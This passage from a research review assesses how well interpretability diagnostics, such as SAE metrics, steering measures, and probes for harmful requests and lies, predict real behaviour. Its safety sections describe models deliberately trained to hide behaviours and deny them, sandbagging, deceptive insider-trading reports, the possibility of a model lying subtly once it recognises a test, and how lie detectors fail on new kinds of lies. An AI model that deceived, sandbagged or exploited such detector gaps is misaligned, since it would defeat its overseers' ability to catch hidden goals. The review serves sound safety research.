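| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

These rows cover true features that are common enough for the SAEs to learn. TPP is useless here at its usual setting of ten features. At 100 or 500 features, it correlates with true quality, but it correlates even more strongly when the test uses rare features that the SAEs should not have learned.

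The case against SCR is less clear at its usual setting, where its correlation of 0.65 is comparable to sparse probing's. However, an SAE with exactly correct features and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When more features are removed, the correlation becomes negative, so a researcher using that setting would tend to prefer worse SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either score.

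Sparse probing has a different weakness, a ceiling effect. With 16 features, its accuracy for single true features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Researchers can therefore use the score to identify a bad SAE, but hardly to distinguish between good ones.

Another of Chanin's tests is relevant to steering with an SAE feature, which means adding the feature's decoder direction to the activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma-2-2B SAE so that features no longer matched their directions. Both versions of sparse probing and the automated interpretability score hardly changed, while SCR and TPP fell to about zero. So sparse probing and automated interpretability, though repeatable, can't detect damage that would ruin steering, whereas SCR and TPP, which Chanin rejects, can. RAVEL, another of the audited evaluations,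 tests whether SAE features can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. Its disentanglement score is about as repeatable as the larger probing suite and does detect the damage, falling from 0.70 to 0.29.

### Good correlational scores without selective steering

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that seem to separate concepts also let researchers steer those concepts separately. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar, so they knew the tense, voice, sentiment and subject area of each. They repeated certain sentences to control how strongly two properties, such as positive sentiment and a science subject area, were correlated. They then trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

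The SAEs did well on most correlational measures. Disentanglement, which is high when each feature helps to predict only one concept, was high for all SAE types. Completeness, which is high when a single feature is enough to predict a concept, was low, and probes typically needed about ten features to reach full accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with a single feature would rarely affect other concepts but might be too weak.

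Steering with a concept's best feature often changed other concepts too. The selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. Its averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and model. At 0.25, the side effects together are four times as large as the intended effect. The sum covers up to nine values of other concepts, such as "past tense" and "science", so the average side effect would then be at least 44% of the intended effect. A few features were much more selective, with a maximum of 1.29. Raising the correlation between two concepts in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently lower selectivity.

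The features did not interfere with one another either. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. So each feature alone must have affected several concepts. Disentanglement doesn't measure this because it depends on when a feature is active, whereas steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction. Strong steering may have contributed, since the main test raised each feature to five times its highest normal activation.

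*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Suppose two features are always active together in ordinary text, but later layers use only one of them. The features correlate equally well with the output, but steering with the unused one doesn't change the output. Observed activations and outputs can't distinguish the two, because they never show one feature changing without the other. The paper proves that such observations generally determine neither the size nor the sign of an intervention's effect when the intervention moves activations in a direction that doesn't occur in the data.

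Gradients can be used to predict how changing an activation will affect the output. For a small change Δ to an activation h, the output F changes by approximately Δᵀ∇F(h), which takes one backward pass to compute. Guo and colleagues tested such predictions by removing single features. In the cases where removal had an effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time, compared with only 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes' low figures may partly come from cases where they predicted no change, since they read only the last token and miss features that are active only earlier in the text.

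The proof only rules out a guarantee, so scores based on observed activations can still correlate with steering effects, as the signal-to-noise ratio did in Bhattarai and Alhanai's datasets. The proof also doesn't directly apply to A_lin, which uses the model's output step in addition to its activations. But A_lin ignores the layers between the steered layer and the output, so it can't determine the effect of steering at an early layer either.

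### What artificial ground truth can show

Known features and concepts are most useful for refuting general claims. Mueller and colleagues needed only four concepts to show that high disentanglement doesn't guarantee selective steering, but four are too few to estimate how often such failures occur in a language model. The study's sentences were also much more uniform than ordinary text, and the labels describe the sentences, so we can't tell from them which features the model uses.

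Success on artificial data is weaker evidence. Every activation in SynthSAEBench-16k is a sum of fixed directions, which is what SAEs assume. Sparse probing might work well there and fail on a real concept that has no such direction. Chanin combined features with "and" and "or" to imitate broader human concepts, just as "the letter L" covers both the capital and the small letter. Nobody knows whether a concept such as deception has a similar structure in a real model.

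The results also change with the simulator's settings. Chanin repeated the tests with features that were active more often, less often or with more variable strength. For features that the SAEs should not have learned, the correlation between sparse probing and true quality was 0.23 in the original version but ranged from 0.13 to 0.73 in the variants. The correlation for SCR ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin considers this range too wide to be explained by sampling noise in the test tasks, but each variant had only five normally trained SAEs. With so few, the 95% interval is −0.90 to 0.86 for the lowest SCR correlation and 0.09 to 0.99 for the highest. These intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

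Researchers can draw test concepts at random from artificial data, because the simulator has a complete list of its features. They can't do this with a real language model. They could rank the 35 SAEs using five random concepts, repeat this with many other sets of five, and see how often the ranking changes. Chanin drew new test concepts with three seeds, but mainly reports averages over them. A full study would directly measure the error from the choice of concepts, although the size of that error could be quite different in a real model.

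## Tests on safety-critical concepts

Deception, flattery and harmful intent are harder to check than the known features of artificial data or simple facts such as whether Japan is in Asia, and they barely appear in the concept sets used to validate steering diagnostics. The only safety-related family among Billa's controlled families is "dangerous versus safe", which scored zero, and Bhattarai and Alhanai's seven SafetyBench datasets consist of multiple-choice questions. Most of the direct evidence comes from detectors, meaning probes or other classifiers meant to flag lies or harmful requests. Researchers build a detector on convenient examples and hope that its accuracy there predicts its accuracy on dangerous ones.

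### What makes these concepts harder to validate

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that the field lacks examples of highly capable, misaligned models that lie strategically about their goals. Without natural examples, researchers have to prompt or train a model to lie and then extrapolate.

Labels for safety-critical concepts such as lying depend on what the model believes or intends. The text alone shows that a sentence about Paris concerns Europe, but a false sentence is a lie only if the model believes it is false. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green may believe the claim or may repeat it automatically. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) looked for lies by asking models the same question neutrally and under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the resulting labels with all the available information,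 about 25% of them changed.

Deception can also extend over a long conversation. If a model misleads someone by leaving out a fact, there may be no false sentence or single token at which to read the activations.

Finally, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. It could lie in an obvious way while researchers evaluate a detector and save subtler lies for real use. This is not a concern with concepts like "Europe versus Asia". Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has examined this risk directly for lie detection.

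### Harmful requests

Harmful requests are the easiest of these concepts to label, because a person can usually judge one by reading it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features detect such requests more robustly than ordinary linear probes. They trained both on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They added jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless tasks, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

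The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on these new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on unseen prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the new kinds. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Training the linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation lowered its performance by only 0.002 on unseen prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts. If the researchers had run only the first, easier test, they would have concluded that the SAE preserves practically all the relevant information.

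A linear probe can be nearly perfect on prompts from its training datasets and still transfer poorly to other datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate ordinary instructions from one of two sets of malicious prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on unseen prompts from the same datasets, but they recognised only 0% to 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

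Some of this drop could come from a badly placed threshold, which would not affect an AUROC. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because one of the probes for Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset and none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% after the researchers reworded them. The probes had apparently learned how malicious prompts are phrased.

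Smith and colleagues had found a similar cue in their own data. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before training the final probes and included harmless prompts that look harmful. These changes probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, although the studies also used different models and layers.

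Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they report that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This can happen if a probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 10 per token and every other token scores zero. The average is 1 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but 0.01 in a prompt of 20,000.

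The researchers solved this largely by using the highest-scoring tokens or short windows of text instead of the overall average. For other changes in the input, they also needed varied training data. Their best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini. However, the improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the detector. The study is therefore good evidence for transfer to changes the researchers anticipated and tested, but weaker evidence for transfer to unanticipated ones.

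### Directions for truth

A lie detector would be easier to validate if models represented all truths and falsehoods along one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B does this, using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

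The probes failed on two other datasets. In the first, a model answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count true statements as lies. Probes trained on the original five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these two datasets, barely better than chance, even though they had succeeded on all five.

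Results from the second dataset also depend heavily on the definition of a lie. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.72, so it does carry information about truth, but with the opposite sign, as one would expect from training labels that mark true statements as lies. Someone who rejects this definition of lying could reasonably discount the result.

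A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. But the training data included examples of every kind in the test, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie. To test that, they would have to train on all kinds but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each kind. They also warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

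A direction that works for detection may also be the wrong one for steering. On factual questions, adding directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on average, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it.

The same study proposes a diagnostic for transfer, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probe directions a and b:

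similarity = aᵀΣb / √[(aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb)].

Here a is the probe trained on one dataset, b is a probe trained on the dataset a is supposed to transfer to, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in that second dataset. Unlike ordinary cosine similarity, this measure gives little weight to dimensions where the activations hardly vary. Across pairs of datasets, it explains 98% of the variance in AUROC after transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, a follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), covers 24 datasets, including tasks unrelated to truth, and finds that the measure explains more than 93% of the variance in every condition.

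These figures look like outstanding predictive validity, but the follow-up also proves why they are so high. Let s be the distance between the average probe scores of the two classes, measured in within-class standard deviations. With equally large classes and normally distributed scores,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula holds when the best possible probe separates the classes very well. If s is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity 0.45. If s is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both numbers are functions of the same s, and the relationship between them happens to be nearly straight.

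The similarity helps in comparing probes and understanding why they transfer. It can't forecast performance on untested deception, because computing b requires labelled examples of that deception, and anyone who had those could measure the AUROC directly. The proposed follow-up is to find the second direction without labels, which would allow the similarity to forecast performance, but this still needs testing.

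### Lies in new situations

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in role-played scenarios. The correction changed only the threshold, so this part of the disagreement does not concern what the probe measures.

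In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used four of the same datasets to study transfer in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it in three other situations. In the first, a model involved in insider trading reports on its actions, and in the second, it answers a follow-up question about them. In the third, sandbagging, the model deliberately performs below its ability.

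| Test situation | Probe trained on role-play (AUROC) | Directions chosen with labels from the test situation | Directions chosen by a language model without those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up on insider trading | 0.87 | Little room for improvement | Little room for improvement |
| Report on insider trading | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

For the middle column, the researchers started from the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. They picked the 8 to 15 that transferred best, then trained the probe on the role-play data using only those directions. The high values show that the role-play data contain a usable signal, but the researchers needed labelled examples from the new situation to find it.

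The last column shows the results of using a language model to judge which directions expressed a general contrast, based on the examples with the highest and lowest values on each direction. This recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider-trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging, the least familiar situation. The method is promising because it needs no examples of the new kind of lie, but two informative test situations on one model are weak evidence of how well it would work in a third.

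Hopkins and colleagues covered more kinds of lies, using 12 settings in which models contradict their stated beliefs, deny abilities, agree with users or misreport their reasoning. They fine-tuned a Gemma-3 model to answer whether it had lied, rather than training a probe. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data. On held-out kinds, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data did not help, unlike with cyberattack requests.

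Detectors transferred to behaviors that were superficially similar to the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately chose bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to be incapable. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

Doubtful labels may have contributed to the drop, but random errors can't explain it. If more than 5% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, no detector could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on balanced data. The labels could instead follow a regular pattern within each setting, such as agreement with the user. A detector can learn that pattern almost perfectly, but the pattern won't help it in a setting where lies look different.

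Other results are more favourable. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports probes that distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions with more than 90% accuracy in some larger reasoning models. This is good evidence that a probe can detect one kind of deception, though it doesn't test whether the probe transfers to another. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, the large model Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether a lie had occurred. However, some of the lies were easy to identify from the transcript. In one setting, for example, the system prompt told the model to lie.

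### Lies that researchers train into a model

When a model is prompted to lie, its input contains the instruction to lie, so a detector may respond to the instruction instead of the lie. Cooney and colleagues therefore compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned in training. For the prompted lies, they used about 5,000 answers to general-knowledge questions that the models could answer correctly under a neutral prompt.

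The trained lies came from 13 "model organisms", models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. One type answers every user as if they were female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. Each model mentions its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but denies it in the answer.

The study tested three detectors that don't read this reasoning. The first is the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second prompts the model with "did you lie in the last message?" and applies a probe to the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The third prompts the model with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its original answer and classifies the model by the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of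 honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Good results on prompted lies clearly did not predict good results on trained ones. The paper says the values for prompted lies come from the same models, but its separate results for the two base models average about 0.90, 0.91 and 0.78 in balanced accuracy. With those starting values, the drops would still be large, but the "did you lie?" probe would already be slightly ahead on prompted lies. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether results on prompted lies can at least rank detectors correctly.

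The Goldowsky-Dill probe scores a trained lie higher than an honest answer 75% of the time, but its classifications are almost useless. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, which is evidently wrong for these models. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. To find that threshold, a safety team would need labelled examples of the lies it wants to catch.

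Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary model to behave like the one that hides its belief about gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance, so they fail on this behaviour even without training. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training causes this probe to fail. This control covers only one of the three families of behaviour.

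The 13 models also provide less evidence than 13 independent tests would. They cover only seven behaviours in three families, and all come from two closely related base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For predicting how the results carry over to a new hidden behaviour, the sample size is at most seven.

### Whether the trained models are really lying

If a model organism doesn't believe the opposite of what it states, a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement may be correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. AuditBench, for example, is a collection of models with 14 hidden behaviours, each trained not to confess. The AuditBench paper checks that the behaviours occur, but not that they reflect a belief. That may be enough to test whether an auditor can find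 a hidden behaviour, but not to test a lie detector.

It is easier to establish that a model holds a belief if the belief affects tasks that never mention it. The researchers asked their gender models to translate sentences into languages whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the trained belief in 60% of these cases with one base model and 78% with the other. An earlier model organism, trained to believe that its user is female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming when answering 94% of new maths questions, including problems disguised as stories.

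A model's own statements can be poor evidence of its beliefs. Llama-3.3-70B, the base of many existing model organisms, gave false confessions to 31 of 160 questions about hidden behaviours it had never learned. The two Qwen models did so 1 and 4 times. Labels for prompted lies can also be wrong. In one setting of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies, an automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels on answers marked as lies.

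Better verification creates a circular problem, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states is itself lie detection. Suppose half of all lies are visible in a model's written reasoning, and a judge that reads the reasoning catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. The judge would catch 55% of all lies, but researchers who include only visible lies in their test would measure 90%. Cooney and colleagues verified their model organisms through written reasoning, and a judge that reads this reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to how they selected the organisms.

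Role-play may also differ from natural deception. A model playing a company spokesperson may deny a product fault because the character would, without representing the denial as its own lie. Natural deception might arise at a different stage of training and leave different traces in the activations. It could be easier or harder to detect than either substitute.

A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can still be useful as one of several tools in an audit, and researchers can test whether it is useful without proving anything about the model's beliefs. Claiming with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal requires much more, and Cooney and colleagues think current detectors are far from supporting such a claim.

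### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are difference-of-means vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A natural way to validate one is to fine-tune many models, measure how far each model's activations moved along the vector, and correlate that shift with how strongly the model displays the trait.

A high correlation of this kind would support predictions about the same trait in other fine-tuned models. Even with a hundred models, it would provide little evidence about a new trait, such as deceptiveness, because the sample size for that question is the number of traits. If the method worked for three traits out of three, it could still fail for up to 63% of traits, by the same calculation as for concepts that pass a threshold. That limit assumes the three traits were a random sample.

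A single trait can cover very different behaviours. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil as actively seeking to harm people out of malice and hatred. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides it into harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a challenge, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. Harm in response to a challenge and harm justified by ideals were rare in the evil answers it analysed, and sycophantic answers rarely took the form of emotional validation. An average score for a trait can therefore hide failures on its rarer forms. A model that deceives people for a supposedly good cause may also fall outside a definition based on malice.

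### From chat to agents

Researchers usually calibrate steering on single chat replies, but safety teams increasingly need it for agents, which use tools over many steps. In July 2026, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compared vectors that induce or prevent refusals in both settings, varying the steering strength in each. It tested six models, for a total of eight combinations of model and aim (inducing or preventing refusals), and gave the agents simulated tools.

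An earlier study by the same researcher summarised transfer as the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at one strength. The new study shows that this ratio depends heavily on the chosen strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rises from 0.07 to 1.11 as the strength changes. For inducing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, it falls from 10 to 0.8. In all five combinations where the ratio could be assessed reliably, steering looked stronger in the agent than in chat at one strength and weaker at another.

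Such reversals can occur when the effect follows an S-shaped curve in both settings but the curves rise at different steering strengths. At low strengths, one setting may respond while the other hardly does, and at high strengths both approach their maximum. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives curves of this shape for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words. That assumption fits typical refusal phrases better than it fits deception.

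The study therefore compares the strength needed for half of the full effect. It excluded two of the eight combinations because it could not trust their readings at the relevant strengths:

| Model and aim | Strength needed in chat | Strength needed in the agent | Agent relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusals | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
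| OLMo-2-7B, prevent refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prevent refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across them. Three of the five models clearly needed less steering strength in the agent than in chat, one needed more, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference. Copying a setting from chat could therefore steer an agent too weakly or far too strongly. Too much strength can make the output incoherent, as happened in one of the excluded combinations.

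The fitted curves level off at almost the same height in chat and agent settings, but the study does not conclude that steering can have an equally large effect in both. When steering is used to prevent refusals, the curve levels off at the lowest refusal rate reached, which doesn't show how many refusals there were to remove. In OLMo-2-7B, the two curves for preventing refusals level off at the same height, yet the amount by which steering can reduce refusals clearly differs between chat and agent. Someone moving from chat to an agent would therefore have to recalibrate the steering strength and measure the effect again. Researchers can do both for refusals because they can count them. For deception, they would need a way to recognise the agent's lies at each strength.

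## Tests across model sizes and families

The amount of steering a model needs can change when it moves from chat to agent tasks. The relationship between diagnostic and criterion might also differ between models, which is a risk for a safety team that validates a diagnostic on a small open model and then applies it to a much larger one. Some researchers have tested this by repeating a study at several sizes of one model, and others by comparing models from different developers.

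### Five sizes of Pythia

Billa computed A_lin and steering effects for 23 of the controlled families in five Pythia models, which are open models of different sizes trained on the same data.

| Parameters | Average peak A_lin | Average steering effect | Families with A_lin above 0.1 | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 0.011 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
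| 410 million | 0.075 | 0.038 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.42 to 0.87 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.022 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.37 to 0.85 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 0.030 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 0.037 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.94 |

The correlation roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. If each model had its own random sample of families, chance would produce a difference this large only 1% to 2% of the time.

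The other columns show less progress than the paper's summary suggests. Billa reports that the average steering effect grows about 3.4-fold, but all of that growth occurs between the two smallest models. The 6.9-billion-parameter model steers no better on average than the 410-million-parameter one. The increase from five to nine families above 0.1 is a result about the diagnostic, not about how well steering works.

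### Better prediction or a wider spread of concepts

Billa suggests that the diagnostic becomes more informative in larger models. A rival explanation is range enhancement, in which larger models spread the concepts further apart. This would raise the correlation even if the steering effects scattered just as widely around the predictions.

Under Thorndike's formula, the standard deviation of A_lin would have to be 3.6 times as large in the 6.9-billion-parameter model to raise the correlation from 0.42 to 0.86, assuming the same slope and scatter in both models. Billa doesn't report the standard deviation for each size, but the average A_lin is 2.1 times as large. If the standard deviation grew by the same factor, the correlation would rise to 0.70, which is more than half of the observed increase. Starting from the 410-million-parameter model, the same calculation gives 0.85, so a wider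 spread could explain almost all of the improvement after that point.

This estimate is rough because Billa uses Spearman correlations, but a similar effect occurs with ranks. When most families score close to zero, minor, incidental details of the prompts determine their order, which becomes more stable as more families rise above zero.

Correlations among only the families with an A_lin above 0.1 would be a better test, but Billa reports one for just one Pythia size, 2.8 billion parameters. Across Billa's five main models, these correlations don't rise with model size (their rank correlation with size is −0.2).

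The Pythia series is therefore good evidence that A_lin doesn't get worse as a model grows to 6.9 billion parameters, but weak evidence that it gets better. Billa could separate the two explanations by publishing the slope and the scatter for each size. If the scatter around the line shrinks in larger models, prediction has improved.

### One list of concepts in several models

Billa also used scores from one model to predict steering in another. A_lin scores from Gemma-2-2B correlate at 0.88 with steering effects on Llama-3.1-8B, almost as high as the 0.91 for Llama's own scores. Across all pairs of models, the correlations range from 0.64 to 0.88. Based on these results, Billa advises screening concepts on a small model first.

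The results from different models are not independent replications, because the models were tested on nearly all the same concept families. A concept family with unusually clear prompts may score high and steer well in every model, and testing a sixth model would only reproduce this effect of which concepts were chosen. The models also resemble one another because developers train them on similar text.

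The extra models add little precision when they are tested on the same families. With 23 families, an average correlation of 0.88 from a single model has a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.95. Five independent studies would narrow it to 0.83 to 0.92. If the sampling errors in the five models correlate at 0.8 because the families are the same, the interval narrows only to 0.75 to 0.94. The same limit applies to the signal-to-noise ratio of Bhattarai and Alhanai, who used the same 38 datasets in all six models.

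Screening on a small model can also miss concepts that only a larger model represents well. Nine families exceed 0.1 in the largest Pythia model but only five do in the smallest, so screening on the smallest would have missed at least four of the nine.

Pairs of models overlap in a similar way. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred a refusal direction and two other tools between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The 11 models form 110 ordered pairs, but each model is in 20 of them. When the researchers resampled whole models instead of pairs, the confidence intervals became two to three times wider.

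Their results are still the most encouraging evidence on model size. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to translate the refusal direction. A map fitted on ordinary questions gave 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction, with an interval of 37% to 70%. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels, raised this to 102%. A direction translated from Llama-3.2-1B then steered Llama-3.1-70B with 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction. But a map fitted only on mathematics problems transferred almost none of the effect. The method needs prompts that bring out the relevant behaviour in both models, and these are easy to find for refusal but much harder to find for deception.

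Armstrong and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for transfer, which measures how much of a tool's direction the map's training data cover. It correlates with transfer success across more than 16,000 runs. But these runs involve only three tools, so they provide little evidence about how well the diagnostic would work for a fourth.

### SAE features linked to refusal

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested a different diagnostic, this time with separate features in each model. They wanted to predict how hard one has to push an SAE feature before the model refuses more requests. They define a feature's steerability as

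α*(f) = min{α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10},

where B is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses and α is the steering strength. A low α* means that the feature is easy to steer. The researchers tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. If none of them raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points, they recorded only that α* is above 20.

Their main diagnostic is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Pushing along one direction also pushes somewhat along similar ones. If the neighbours also promote refusal, a feature with high neighbour density should need a weaker push, so they predict a negative correlation between density and α*. Density can be calculated from the SAE's weights alone, without running the model.

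The researchers first kept the 300 features that were active much more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then discarded those that hardly changed the model's output when activated. The second stage was evidently much stricter for some models than for others, leaving 75 features for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, 100 for each of the other Gemma conditions, 113 for Qwen3-8B and all 300 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlations therefore apply to features already known to have some effect.

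| Model and layer | Relative depth | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation of neighbour density with α* among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
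| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 98 of 113 | About 0 |

Khan and colleagues emphasise that the correlation at layer 20 is stronger in the larger Gemma model. Neighbour density varies slightly less in that model (a standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.053), so a wider spread of scores can't explain the difference. But layer 20 is late in the 26-layer model and near the middle of the 42-layer one. At a relative depth of about 85%, the correlation is stronger in the smaller model (−0.51, compared with −0.33). With so few features, the difference at 85% depth could easily be chance, and the one at layer 20 is borderline. Using an SAE with a dictionary four times as large for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B also changed the correlation from −0.29 to −0.44, which is more than half of the gap between the two model sizes.

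The diagnostic is also too imprecise for choosing a steering strength. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, combining it with the study's other scores distinguishes easy features from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.82, but a regression on the same scores explains almost none of the variation in α*.

Three of the conditions use models of similar size at about half depth, but their results differ sharply. The correlation is −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, −0.19 in Llama and about zero in Qwen. In Qwen, neighbour density does help predict whether a feature reaches the threshold at all, but in the opposite direction from Gemma. Including the features that never reached it gives a correlation of +0.28, so crowded features were harder to steer, and a practitioner who followed the advice from Gemma would have picked the worse features.

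Khan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to BatchTopK, the method used to train the Llama and Qwen SAEs. This is plausible, but the models and the SAE training methods changed together. Separating their effects would require training both types of SAE on the same model. The study also tested only refusal, so it provides no evidence about other behaviours.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

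A diagnostic's thresholds may need to change if the criterion itself changes with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusal. They found that the largest achievable effect shrinks with size, and describe it with the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

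where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve has three adjustable constants and three data points, so its good fit is no evidence for its shape. It gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. Nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and there is hardly any between 13 and 70 billion.

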